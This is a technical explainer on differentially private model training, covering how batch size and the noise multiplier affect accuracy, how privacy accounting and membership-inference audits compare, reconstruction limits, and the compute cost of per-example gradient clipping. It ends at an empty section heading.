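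The noise also raises the batch size needed for the average gradient to be as large as the error in it. The noise has length about σ·C·√M/B, so it matches an average gradient of length 0.1C when B = 10·σ·√M. For a billion parameters and σ = 0.614, that is a batch of about 194,000, compared with 100 for sampling error alone.

### Noise, signal and sampling error

That value of σ comes from VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, using batches of 517,989 sequences. The figures below follow from the formulas above.

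| | B = 517,989 | B = 1,024, same σ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise vector | 0.04C | 19C |
| Greatest possible length of the average clipped gradient | C | C |
| Upper bound on the typical sampling error, C/√B | 0.0014C | 0.031C |
| Noise divided by that bound | 27 | 607 |

Comparing the length of the noise with that of the gradient roughly shows whether a step is mostly progress or mostly random movement. At the larger batch size, the noise is short compared with C, though the average gradient is also shorter than C. At B = 1,024, the noise is at least 19 times as long as the gradient.

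Even with half a million sequences per batch, nearly all the randomness in an update is privacy noise. Doubling the batch at the same σ would therefore almost halve the update's standard deviation, compared with a 29% reduction in ordinary training, where the randomness comes only from sampling.

A model can still learn when the noise vector is longer than the gradient. The noise in the gradient's direction has a standard deviation of only σC/B, or 0.0006C at B = 1,024. The harm from noise in other directions depends on the curvature of the loss, as explained above.

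### Two accounting regimes

Most projects can run only a certain number of epochs, E, because E largely determines the compute. The number of steps, T, is then E·N/B, so doubling the batch size B halves T. Keeping ε the same with the larger batch requires a larger σ, and the size of the increase depends on how large σ already is.

When σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on q√T/σ, the ratio of one record's total contribution to the model's updates to the total noise. At a fixed number of epochs, q√T grows as √B, so σ must grow at the same rate to keep ε fixed. σ/B then falls as 1/√B, as sampling error does in ordinary training. In this regime, small batches add no more noise over the whole run than large ones, so many small steps can again replace a few large ones.

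When the noise multiplier σ is below about 1, the σ needed for a given privacy guarantee hardly changes with the batch size B. Smaller batches use each record in a smaller share of the steps, but those steps still need enough noise to hide it. In this range, doubling the batch size almost halves the noise in the average gradient.

*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* calculated σ for both of its tasks at ε = 8. The image classifier has about 2 million parameters and trained for 80 epochs on CIFAR-10. The language model has about 30 million parameters and trained for one epoch on 586,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The last column is calculated from σ and T.

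| Task | B | Steps T | σ | Noise length ÷ C | Noise ÷ sampling-error bound | Noise over the whole run, σ√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 64 | 62,500 | 0.58 | 12.9 | 103 | 145 |
| Images | 1,024 | 3,906 | 1.07 | 1.5 | 47 | 67 |
| Images | 5,000 | 800 | 1.98 | 0.56 | 40 | 56 |
| Images | 10,000 | 400 | 2.70 | 0.38 | 38 | 54 |
| Images | 25,000 | 160 | 4.14 | 0.23 | 37 | 52 |
| Language | 128 | 4,578 | 0.40 | 17.0 | 192 | 27 |
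| Language | 1,024 | 572 | 0.46 | 2.4 | 78 | 11 |
| Language | 4,096 | 143 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 44 | 6.2 |
| Language | 16,384 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 26 | 3.6 |

The language model stays in the small-σ regime. As its batch grows 128-fold, σ rises only from 0.40 to 0.60, so the noise in each update falls 85-fold, while sampling error would have fallen 11-fold. The image classifier moves from the small-σ regime to the one where noise falls as 1/√B. Between batches of 10,000 and 25,000, its noise falls by a factor of 1.65, close to the 1.58 that the 1/√B rule predicts.

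For the image classifier, the best batch sizes were 5,000 to 10,000 with privacy and at most 256 without it. For the language model, they were 1,024 to 4,096 with privacy and 32 to 64 without it. In both private tasks, the best results came when the norm of the noise was about equal to the clipping norm C, ranging from 0.4 to 2.4 times C. These observations come from two small models, and the paper's convergence theorem does not cover these settings, so it doesn't explain why these batch sizes worked best.

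Past the best batch size, a run has too few steps to learn. With Adam, the private language model's loss fell from 6.87 at B = 128 to 6.33 at B = 1,024, then rose to 7.13 at B = 16,384, where the run had only 36 steps. Without privacy, the loss rose from 3.99 at B = 128 to 4.82 at B = 1,024.

Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured the norms of the gradient and the noise in a 16-layer network during its first epoch on CIFAR-10, with ε = 4 and clipping norm C = 1. At B = 256, the noise norm was 5.71, 17 times the gradient norm of 0.33. At B = 4,096, the noise norm had fallen to 1.01 and the gradient norm had apparently grown to 1.76. An average of gradients clipped to norm 1 cannot have a norm above 1, so the gradient was probably measured before clipping, which would make the true ratio of noise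 to gradient higher than these figures imply.

Less noise per step did not help DP-SGD in those experiments. With the number of epochs held constant, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 37.0% and 39.7% at every batch size from 256 to 4,096. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 20.3% as the batch size grew. However, Shanmugam and colleagues list only one learning rate for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and the largest batch size needs a higher one because it takes a sixteenth as many steps as the smallest. Their accuracies are also far below the 73.5% that De and colleagues reached at the same ε. The experiment is better evidence that large batches need a retuned learning rate than that they don't help.

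### The total amount of noise

In 2023, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023), in *TAN Without a Burn*, gave a simple formula that connects σ, q and T with ε. They define

η² = q²T/(2σ²)

Here η is a signal-to-noise ratio, not a learning rate, and equals q√T/σ up to a factor of √2. Its inverse, 1/η, is the total amount of noise (TAN).

The formula comes from Rényi accounting, which measures the privacy cost at an order α, a number above 1. A higher order gives more weight to the rare outcomes that reveal most about a record. When σ is above 2, one step costs about αq²/(2σ²), so T steps cost αη². Converting this cost into an (ε, δ) guarantee adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The accountant may choose whichever α gives the smallest total, and the best choice gives

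ε ≈ η² + 2η·√ln(1/δ)

In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, N = 50,000, B = 4,096, σ = 3 and T = 2,500, so q is 0.082 and η is 0.965. With δ = 1/N, the formula gives ε = 7.3, close to the 7.1 from the full accounting calculation.

Under the formula, doubling the batch size B and taking a quarter of the steps T at the same noise multiplier σ keeps q²T, and therefore ε, the same, while the run processes half as many examples. Doubling both B and σ at the same T also keeps ε the same, but doubles the compute.

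### Why ε rises sharply at small σ

Sander and colleagues plotted ε against σ while adjusting q to hold η constant. For σ above 2, ε stayed flat, as the formula predicts. As σ fell below 2, ε rose steeply, an effect they call a privacy wall, and below about 0.5 the guarantee was no longer useful.

The cause is that the bound on each step's privacy loss grows exponentially in 1/σ². *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound as a sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of terms containing q^k·exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)). The leading contribution, from k = 2, is proportional to exp(1/σ²) − 1. For large σ this is almost 1/σ², the value in the simple formula. By calculation, it is 3% above 1/σ² at σ = 4, 14% above at σ = 2, 72% above at σ = 1 and 13 times as large at σ = 0.5. Terms with higher k grow even faster as σ falls, because the exponent contains k².

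When σ is large, the noise hides a record even in the steps that use it, and random sampling hides it further. If σ is small, sampling only makes the steps that use the record rarer, and each of those steps still largely reveals its presence.

VaultGemma is far outside the range where the approximation holds. It trained for 100,000 steps, and N is about 12.7 billion if its 13 trillion tokens were divided into sequences of 1,024. The formula then gives ε of about 0.14, but the model's actual guarantee is ε = 2.0, about 14 times larger. To reach 0.14, the accountant would need an order of about 323. At that order and σ = 0.614, the largest exponential is about e^138,000, which no realistic q can offset. For the CIFAR-10 run, the best order was between 4 and 5, where the approximation is still good.

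Sander and colleagues believe the steep rise is real, not a weakness of the accounting method. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who sees every update, and such an attacker can spot a record that the noise hides poorly. This may not hold for an attacker who sees only the finished model.

### Simulating large runs with small batches

If learning depends on σ/B and T, a developer can find good settings with small runs. Sander and colleagues wanted to improve a private ImageNet run with B = 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps, but each attempt took four days on 32 A100 graphics processors. They instead searched for better settings with B = 128 and σ of about 0.02, which keeps σ/B the same and takes 1/128 of the computation. These small runs provide practically no privacy, but their updates are as noisy as those of the private run. The search took less than a day on a single processor.

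One study tested how well small batches stand in for large ones by varying the batch size B while holding the noise-to-batch ratio σ/B and the number of steps T fixed. Accuracy was almost constant on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it fell slowly and linearly with the logarithm of B. The best settings were the same at every batch size from 128 to 1,024. The study's changes raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points at B = 128 and by 5.9 points in the full private run.

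More than half of the simulated gain, 3 points, came from a method that De and colleagues introduced. It makes several altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and averages their gradients before clipping. The copies count as one record, so they use no extra privacy budget, but eight copies require about eight times the gradient computation. In the search, plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum worked best on every architecture tried, which differs from standard practice in non-private training.

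Sander and colleagues then used the formula to choose the number of steps. In small simulations, 18,000 steps with twice the batch size worked better, and the full run confirmed this. The number of passes over the data in the table is calculated from B, T and N = 1.2 million, except for the runs of Shanmugam and colleagues, who report it directly.

| ImageNet from scratch, ε = 8 | B | Passes over the data | Accuracy |
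|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues' method, as reproduced by Sander and colleagues | 16,384 | about 980 | 30.2% |
| Sander and colleagues, better settings | 16,384 | about 980 | 36.1% |
| Sander and colleagues, fewer steps | 32,768 | about 490 | 39.2% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues, DP-SGD | 32,768 | 120 | 24.6% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues, DP-SGD with the Muon optimiser | 32,768 | 120 | 27.3% |

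The earlier record, from De and colleagues, was 32.4%, so the improvement was about 7 points. A comparable network reaches more than 75% without privacy. The ε of 8 covers only the final run. As is common, Sander and colleagues did not count the hyperparameter search, although every simulated run used the training data with almost no protection. They suggest searching on a similar public dataset where one exists.

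It is unclear whether anyone has beaten 39.2% since. Shanmugam and colleagues credit *DiSK*, the optimiser that filters out noise between steps, with the best reported result from scratch on ImageNet. However, *DiSK* compares its result with that of De and colleagues, not with the 39.2% of Sander and colleagues. Shanmugam and colleagues report lower accuracies themselves, but their runs made about a quarter as many passes over the data and were meant to compare optimisers rather than set a record.

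### More data

With B, σ and T fixed, a larger dataset improves privacy without changing the noise in the updates (σ/B), because q = B/N falls and each record is sampled less often. Sander and colleagues trained the same network on different fractions of CIFAR-10, with B = 4,096, σ = 3 and T = 2,500. The third column is calculated from their formula with δ = 1/N.

| Training images N | ε as reported | ε from the formula | Test accuracy |
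|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 150.3 | 149.6 | 59.9% |
| 25,000 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 72.9% |
| 50,000 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 74.0% |

Doubling the data from 25,000 to 50,000 images roughly halved ε and raised accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. The reported ε for 40,000 images is probably a mistake, because going from 40,000 to 50,000 images should lower ε by much more than 0.2.

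On ImageNet, increasing the data from 600,000 to 1.2 million images cut the formula's ε from 18.1 to 8.3 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with the 1.5 points predicted by a simulation with B = 256. Both comparisons add data of the same kind, so they don't show the effect of adding records that are of lower quality or come from another source.

### Choosing the batch size

Advice on batch size depends on whether the number of steps or the number of epochs stays the same.

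Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, studied the case where the number of steps T stays fixed as the batch grows, so larger batches take more compute. They split the variance of the averaged gradient into a part from sampling and a part from privacy noise, which is proportional to (σ/q)². They proved that as T grows, the noise level σ needed for a given guarantee becomes proportional to the sampling rate q. In that limit, a run that samples 1% of the data at each step needs a hundredth of the noise of a run that uses all of it, but it also divides by a batch a hundredth as large, so the noise in the average is the same. Larger batches then help only by reducing the sampling part.

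With fewer steps, larger batches also reduce the privacy noise. In numerical checks, σ/q always fell as q rose, with the largest penalty at the smallest q. Räisä and colleagues conclude that random sampling saves compute but does not by itself improve accuracy. A developer with unlimited compute would use the whole dataset at every step.

In the ImageNet simulations, however, smaller batches did slightly better at the same σ/B and T, even though their sampling error was larger. Sander and colleagues suggest that some sampling randomness helps networks find better solutions, as other researchers have seen in ordinary training. The proof is about variance, and lower variance does not always make a neural network more accurate.

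Sander and colleagues recommend keeping σ between 2 and 4. Below 2, doubling both B and σ lowers accuracy little or not at all and can greatly reduce ε. Above 4, halving both cuts compute in half and leaves ε almost unchanged. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest plotting σ/B against B for the chosen number of steps and using the batch size where the curve flattens.

*On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that this plot fails when the number of epochs is fixed. They fine-tuned a small image model, pretrained on public photographs, for eight epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The curve of σ/B never flattened and was lowest when every step used the full dataset. That left only eight steps and gave worse accuracy than smaller batches.

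Rehn and colleagues look instead at the noise over the whole run, σ√T. At small ε, this stays nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes. Their rule is to use the smallest batch in that range, which gives the most steps for nearly the same total noise, as long as the run has a minimum number of steps. That minimum was about 20 on CIFAR-100 and differed between datasets.

When compute is limited, stronger privacy favors smaller batches. A smaller ε requires a larger σ, so σ grows as √B over a wider range of batch sizes. In that range, taking more steps with smaller batches adds no noise overall. At a larger ε, σ is small and reducing the batch size adds noise, so larger batches are better even though they allow fewer steps.

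The rule also fits the two tasks in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*. For the image classifier, σ√T levels off at a batch of about 5,000, where the range of best batches begins. For the language model, it keeps falling up to the largest batch, so the minimum number of steps sets the limit. The best runs there took between 143 and 572 steps, far more than the 20 that Rehn and colleagues needed. Their models were pretrained on public data, and the main experiments updated only 0.5% to 1.5% of the parameters, so the models had much less to learn from the private data.

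An older rule of thumb from Abadi and colleagues is to use a batch size near √N. For these two tasks, that would be about 220 images, which is more than 20 times too small, and 770 sequences, which is a little below the best range.

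## Whether the noise is more than privacy requires

Developers use accounting software to choose a σ that limits what an attacker could learn, even one who knows almost everything about the training run. Real attackers usually know much less. If ε greatly overstates what they could learn, developers are adding more noise, and losing more accuracy, than privacy requires.

### The attacker that the accounting assumes

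*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the privacy guarantee as a game. A challenger takes two datasets that differ in one record, runs a step of DP-SGD on one of them, and gives the attacker the resulting update. The attacker has both datasets, knows the sampling rate q and the noise multiplier σ, and has to tell which dataset the challenger used.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) specify that, at every step of a run, this attacker sees the noisy average and the batch size, and already knows the sum of the clipped gradients of all the other records in the batch. The attacker can multiply the average by the batch size and subtract that sum. The result is pure noise if the batch did not contain the target record, and noise plus the record's clipped gradient if it did. The analysis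 also assumes the worst possible record, whose gradient has length C and a direction that the attacker can compute.

The attacker can then ignore the noise in every other direction and reduce each step to a single number. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, this number follows a bell curve centred on 1/σ if the step used the record and on 0 if it did not. With VaultGemma's σ of 0.614, the two centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart. The number of parameters M does not affect this attack, so ε depends on σ, q and T but not on M.

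The case that this sets the noise too high runs as follows:

1. The accounting protects against an attacker who sees every update.
2. Developers usually publish only the final model.
3. For some kinds of training, proofs about an attacker who sees only the final model give a smaller ε for the same noise.
4. Attacks on privately trained models usually infer much less than ε allows.
5. Even a large ε stops an attacker from reconstructing a long secret in the training data.

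If all of this holds for large neural networks, a developer could add less noise, report a larger ε and expose people to little extra risk.

### Publishing only the final model

Standard accounting adds up the privacy loss of all T steps as if the developer had published every intermediate model. When only the last model is public, noise from later steps also helps hide a record's earlier contributions. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) describes a simple case in which a record contributes once and the other records' gradients never change. Noise then accumulates over the remaining steps, and the record's privacy loss falls in proportion to 1/√T.

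Hidden-state analyses, also called last-iterate analyses, prove bounds on the privacy loss that level off as training continues. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares two families of them. One assumes that updates never push two models further apart, and its bound rises with the number of steps before levelling off. The other assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss (a bowl that curves upward in every direction), and its bound approaches a plateau exponentially fast. Under standard accounting, ε keeps growing with the number of steps T, so a plateau would allow much less noise in a long run. But Lin and colleagues note that even for strongly convex losses, existing bounds typically require the loss to be either very strongly curved or very smooth.

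Neural networks do not have convex losses. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) proves that the privacy loss also plateaus for smooth non-convex losses if the parameters stay inside a bounded region. Its bound grows with the square of the region's diameter, whereas the convex bound grows in proportion to the diameter. Cebere and colleagues consider a similar restriction in earlier work unrealistic for large networks.

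A tighter privacy bound for releasing only the final model cannot hold for every loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss function whose gradient runs the best statistical test for whether a given record was in the training data and stores the running result in the next model. The final model therefore reveals as much as the whole sequence of models, and in an experiment the measured privacy loss matched the theoretical ε. This loss would not be used to train a useful model, but DP-SGD's guarantee covers all losses, so a tighter bound has to be proved specifically for the losses people use.

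Cebere and colleagues looked for leakage in more ordinary training. Their attacker chose a sequence of gradients in advance, put the full length C into a single parameter, and compared that parameter's starting and final values. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker inserted the crafted gradient at all 250 steps, the measured leakage reached the accounted ε, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. When the attacker inserted it only every 5 or 25 steps, in runs long enough to keep the accounted ε the same, the measured leakage fell below that ε, and it fell further when the insertions were rarer.

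To find out whether a stronger attacker could close this gap, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker design the loss as well. In small simulations, hiding the intermediate models still gave no protection when the batch was large relative to the noise. With small batches, the privacy loss settled below the accounted value but above zero. However, private training needs large batches. By the simulations' criterion, hiding the models need not help VaultGemma, which used batches of half a million sequences with σ = 0.614. The designed loss, though, makes all the other gradients in a batch point in the same direction at full length, and the researchers think a real record is unlikely to have that effect. It remains open whether hiding the models gives ordinary networks extra protection.

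### What audits measure

An auditor attacks the training procedure by training many models, half of them with a planted record, and guessing from each model whether the record was included. The error rates of these guesses give a lower bound on the true ε, while privacy accounting gives an upper bound.

For each audit in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models with a planted record and 200 without it. The accounted guarantee was ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the attacker saw only the final model.

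| Planted record | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 | Measured ε, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

An ε of 0.47 would let an attacker go from 50% to 62% certainty, and 3.46 would allow 97%. All six figures are far below 10, but the experiment could not have directly confirmed a value near 10. Even an attack that made no mistakes on 400 models would support an ε of only about 4 at 95% confidence. Modi and colleagues get past this limit by assuming that the attack's errors are Gaussian, a common shortcut that can overstate the leakage.

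Other audits have come close to the accounted ε. Annamalai recounts that the first audits found a large gap between the measured and accounted values. The first audit to close it used worst-case datasets and an attacker who saw every intermediate model, and a later one did so with ordinary datasets. Modi and colleagues also cite audits that came within about 30% of the accounted ε with only the final model visible. These results depend on unusual conditions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), tight audits of the final model typically use "pathological" datasets, which can ruin the model's accuracy.

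Some of the near-matches between audited and theoretical ε are also weaker than they looked. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors had tried several decision thresholds on the same results and reported the best one, which inflates the lower bound on ε. After correction, the bounds were 5% to 93% smaller. Uncorrected audits exceeded the theoretical ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. The correction removes some evidence of leakage but doesn't show that the models leak less.

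Low measured leakage is poor evidence of safety because a later attack may find more. HAMP, a defence with no formal guarantee, hides a model's confidence in its predicted labels but leaves the labels unchanged. An attack that used only the labels got around it by querying the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image. When Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack, it identified 28.5% of planted records and falsely flagged only 0.1% of the others.

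Some implementations may add too little noise. Wang and colleagues show that leakage can exceed the reported guarantee when software divides the noisy sum by the actual batch size. One extra record makes the divisor slightly larger and the noise slightly smaller, and an attacker can detect the change by comparing the noise across many parameters. Their audits of four published methods found this excess leakage, although on small datasets. Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data avoids the problem, because it only post-processes the noisy sum.

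### Reconstruction at large ε

Reconstructing a secret is harder for an attacker than detecting whether a record was present. The figures below apply the earlier limit for rare examples, e^ε·p + δ, to a secret that appears in one record and about which the attacker has no other information. Here p is the probability that a blind guess is correct, and the figures omit δ.

| Secret | Chance of a blind guess | Highest chance at ε = 8 | Highest chance at ε = 20 |
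|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | no limit |
| Nine-digit identity number | 1 in a billion | 3 in a million | 49% |
| Random 128-bit encryption key | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |

For the encryption key, δ is far larger than the figures shown, so it sets the limit. At most about 1.4 bits of the secret can leak per unit of ε. At ε = 8 that is 11.5 bits, most of the 13.3 bits in a four-digit PIN.

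At ε = 8, the guarantee still protects a long random number but does little to hide whether a record was in the data. That may be enough for a developer who worries only about a model repeating identity numbers, but not for a clinic whose patient list is itself confidential. Even the identity number loses its protection if the attacker has already narrowed it to a few candidates, or if it appears in three records, which raises the effective ε to 24.

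### A lower limit on σ

Ertan and van Dijk assume the worst-case attacker and ask how little noise can still give meaningful privacy. An attacker guessing whether a record was in the data can make two errors, a false alarm or a miss. The trade-off curve f(α) is the lowest miss rate any attack can achieve with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Random guessing gives the straight line 1 − α, and a curve close to that line means strong privacy. The separation κ is the greatest distance between the curve and the line, and it ranges from 0 for perfect privacy to 1/√2, or about 0.71, for no privacy. At the point of greatest separation, the two error rates add up to 1 − √2·κ.

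Their theorem covers one epoch of T steps over shuffled data, with each record in exactly one batch. At least one of these inequalities must then hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln T)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln T))

In the proof, an attacker collects one number from each of the T steps and guesses that the record was present if the largest number exceeds 1/σ. The step that used the record gives a number centred on 1/σ, so it exceeds this threshold half the time. Without the record, the largest of the T numbers rarely exceeds √(2 ln T). If σ is below 1/√(2 ln T), the threshold is above √(2 ln T), and the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/√(4π ln T). The same limit on σ applies to random sampling, but the bound on κ is about 37% lower because a record has roughly a 37% chance of missing the whole epoch.

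VaultGemma took about 24,500 steps per epoch, based on the estimate above of 12.7 billion sequences. For that T, the threshold is σ = 0.22. With less noise than that, κ would be at least 0.32, and an attacker's two error rates could sum to 0.54 or less, compared with 1 for random guessing. VaultGemma used σ = 0.614, almost three times the threshold, so the theorem does not restrict it.

The theorem adds little for developers who want a small ε, because ε rises so steeply as σ falls that they already need more noise than the theorem's threshold. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is σ = 0.29, at which a privacy accountant gives ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25.

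Ertan and van Dijk also trained networks with σ set exactly at the threshold. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results after 25 epochs on shuffled data.

| Batch size B | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

On a news-classification task, private training with batches of 128 reduced the accuracy of a 136-million-parameter language model from 91.4% to 82.6%. These losses are probably larger than necessary, because Ertan and van Dijk tuned the optimiser without noise and reused those settings for the private runs, adjusting only the clipping norm C. The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 also shrinks from 39 points to 6 as the batch grows, because the noise-to-batch ratio falls even though σ rises. At the largest batch, however, the non-private model performs poorly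 too.

Ertan and van Dijk write that the limit is "not inherent to DP-SGD as an algorithm" and attribute it to the assumed adversary. They suggest studying definitions of privacy that hold for most datasets drawn from a population instead of every possible one. Hiding the intermediate models under the present definition would help only if researchers could prove that later training obscures a record's influence in ordinary networks, and hidden-state research has not yet produced such a proof.

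### Equal budgets, unequal exposure

Many combinations of σ, B, N and T give the same (ε, δ), but some leave people more exposed to membership inference than others. One reason is that (ε, δ) describes the trade-off curve at only one place, so two curves can agree there and differ elsewhere. The figures below are calculated for two single-step runs, both with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| | Whole dataset in the batch, σ = 2 | 1% of the dataset in the batch, σ = 0.57 |
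|---|---|---|
| Attacker's best accuracy, starting from 50% | 60% | 50.3% |
| Records caught, with 1 false alarm in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Best accuracy if the attacker knows which records the batch would include | 60% | 81% |

The two runs protect records almost equally well against an attacker who tolerates very few false alarms. The sampled run is much safer against an attacker who guesses about a random record, because 99% of records never enter the batch. But its noise is much weaker protection for the records that do, so it is the worse choice if the attacker knows which records were sampled.

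Leakage can also differ because the accountant computes ε for the worst-case record and loss, while a real run has particular ones. Cebere and colleagues show this at a fixed accounted ε by inserting gradients every 1, 5 or 25 steps.

Modi and colleagues used this difference by dropping the five records with the most extreme gradients in each class after each epoch, up to 10% of the training set over the whole run. They proved that this leaves DP-SGD's guarantee unchanged. In the six audits in the table above, measured ε fell to 0 in four cases and to 0.07 and 0.69 in the others, while test accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The audits favour the filter because the planted records were the kind of outliers it was designed to remove. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered models leak less than the theory allows or current attacks cannot detect the leakage.

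## The computing cost of one private training step

Tighter privacy proofs could reduce the noise that DP-SGD needs, but they would not make a training step faster, because generating the noise takes little time. Clipping is the slow part. It requires the length of every example's gradient, and ordinary training never calculates those gradients separately.

### Why the summed gradient is cheap

Most parameters in a modern network belong to linear layers. A linear layer with d inputs and p outputs has p·d parameters. During the forward pass, the training software stores each layer's inputs. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, then works from the last layer to the first and produces an error signal for each example at each layer. The error signal has p numbers, one per output, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that output increased slightly.

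The layer's gradient for one example is the outer product of the input and the error signal. This is a table with d rows and p columns, where each entry is one input number times one error number. Ordinary training needs only the sum of these tables over the batch, which the software can compute with a single matrix multiplication by stacking the inputs in one matrix and the error signals in another. Graphics processors do this very quickly, and the result has p·d entries regardless of batch size.

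DP-SGD cannot use the sum of the gradients because the length of each gradient cannot be recovered from it. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, but they add up to zero.

Storing each example's gradient separately takes too much memory. One gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes 4 GB at 32 bits per number, so 32 of them take 128 GB. The A100, the graphics processor used in most of the tests below, has 40 or 80 GB. A batch the size of VaultGemma's would need about two million GB.

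### Clipping without storing every gradient

Splitting the batch solves part of the problem. The software processes a few examples at a time, clips each example's gradient, adds the results to a running total and adds the noise once at the end. The update and the privacy guarantee are the same as for one large batch. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 25,000 images on processors that could hold fewer than 300 at once. In the formulas below, b is the number of examples that the processor handles at once.

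With b = 1, DP-SGD needs hardly more memory than ordinary training, but it leaves most of the processor idle. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a small recurrent network that trained 1,000 times slower with TensorFlow Privacy, an early library that ran a separate backward pass for each example.

The usual compromise is to vectorise the per-example gradients, calculating b outer products in parallel and keeping them in memory until they are clipped. *Opacus* (2021) describes a widely used library from Meta that does this for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Google's equivalent for its own framework, JAX, is JAX-Privacy. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) explain in *JAX-Privacy* that users can set b anywhere from one example to the whole batch, and that a larger b is faster but uses more memory.

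A second family of methods uses the fact that clipping needs only the length of each gradient. When a layer's gradient is the outer product of its input and error signal, its length is the product of their lengths. Suppose the input is (3, 4), of length 5, and the error signal is (1, 2, 2), of length 3. The gradient has the six entries 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and its length is 15. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this norm trick uses 8,192 numbers instead of calculating 16.8 million gradient entries. Adding the squared lengths over all layers and taking the square root gives the length of the example's whole gradient.

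Sequences make the trick more expensive. A language model applies the same layer to all S tokens of a sequence, so the sequence's gradient is the sum of S outer products. These can reinforce or cancel each other, so the calculation has to compare every pair of tokens t and u:

‖g‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(eₜ · eᵤ)

Here aₜ and eₜ are the layer's input and error signal at token t. The software builds one S × S matrix of inner products between inputs and another of inner products between error signals, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results. The two matrices hold 2S² numbers per example, compared with p·d for the gradient.

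After computing the lengths, the software can get the sum of the clipped gradients without computing each one separately. It multiplies each example's loss by that example's clipping factor (1 if the gradient's length is at most C, otherwise C divided by its length) and runs a second, ordinary backward pass on the weighted total. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) and C = 1, the factors are 0.2 and 1. The gradient of 0.2 times the first loss plus the second loss is (0.9, 1.2), which equals the sum of the clipped gradients. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) brought this combination, called ghost clipping, to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

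The second backward pass repeats work from the first. A backward pass has two halves that take equal computation. The first calculates the error signals, and the second multiplies them by the inputs to get the gradient. Bu and colleagues' method, book-keeping, runs only the first half, finds the length of each example's gradient, scales each example's error signals by its clipping factor, and then runs the second half once. It must keep every layer's error signals in memory until it has all the lengths. These signals take less space than per-example gradients as long as a sequence has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs.

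The table gives Bu and colleagues' formulas for one linear layer. The last two columns are calculated for 32 sequences and a layer with 8,192 × 2,048 parameters, at 32 bits per number. They leave out the error signals that book-keeping stores.

| Method | Operations | Extra memory | At 1,024 tokens | At 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6bSpd | none | none | none |
| One example at a time | 6bSpd | none | none | none |
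| Vectorised per-example gradients | 8bSpd | bpd, for all layers at once | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Ghost clipping | 10bSpd + 2bS²(p + d) | 2bS² | 0.27 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Book-keeping | 6bSpd + 2bS²(p + d) | 2bS² | 0.27 GB | 4.3 GB |

The norm trick saves memory when 2S² is smaller than p·d, which holds at 1,024 tokens but not at 4,096. For the same layer, calculating the norms adds about 21% to the operations of ordinary training at 1,024 tokens and 83% at 4,096.

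Image networks can have the same problem, because a convolutional layer applies its weights at every position in an image. In the first layer of VGG11, an older network, the trick needs five billion numbers per image to avoid storing a gradient of 1,700 numbers. Bu and colleagues therefore use whichever method needs less memory for each layer.

### Where the shortcuts break down

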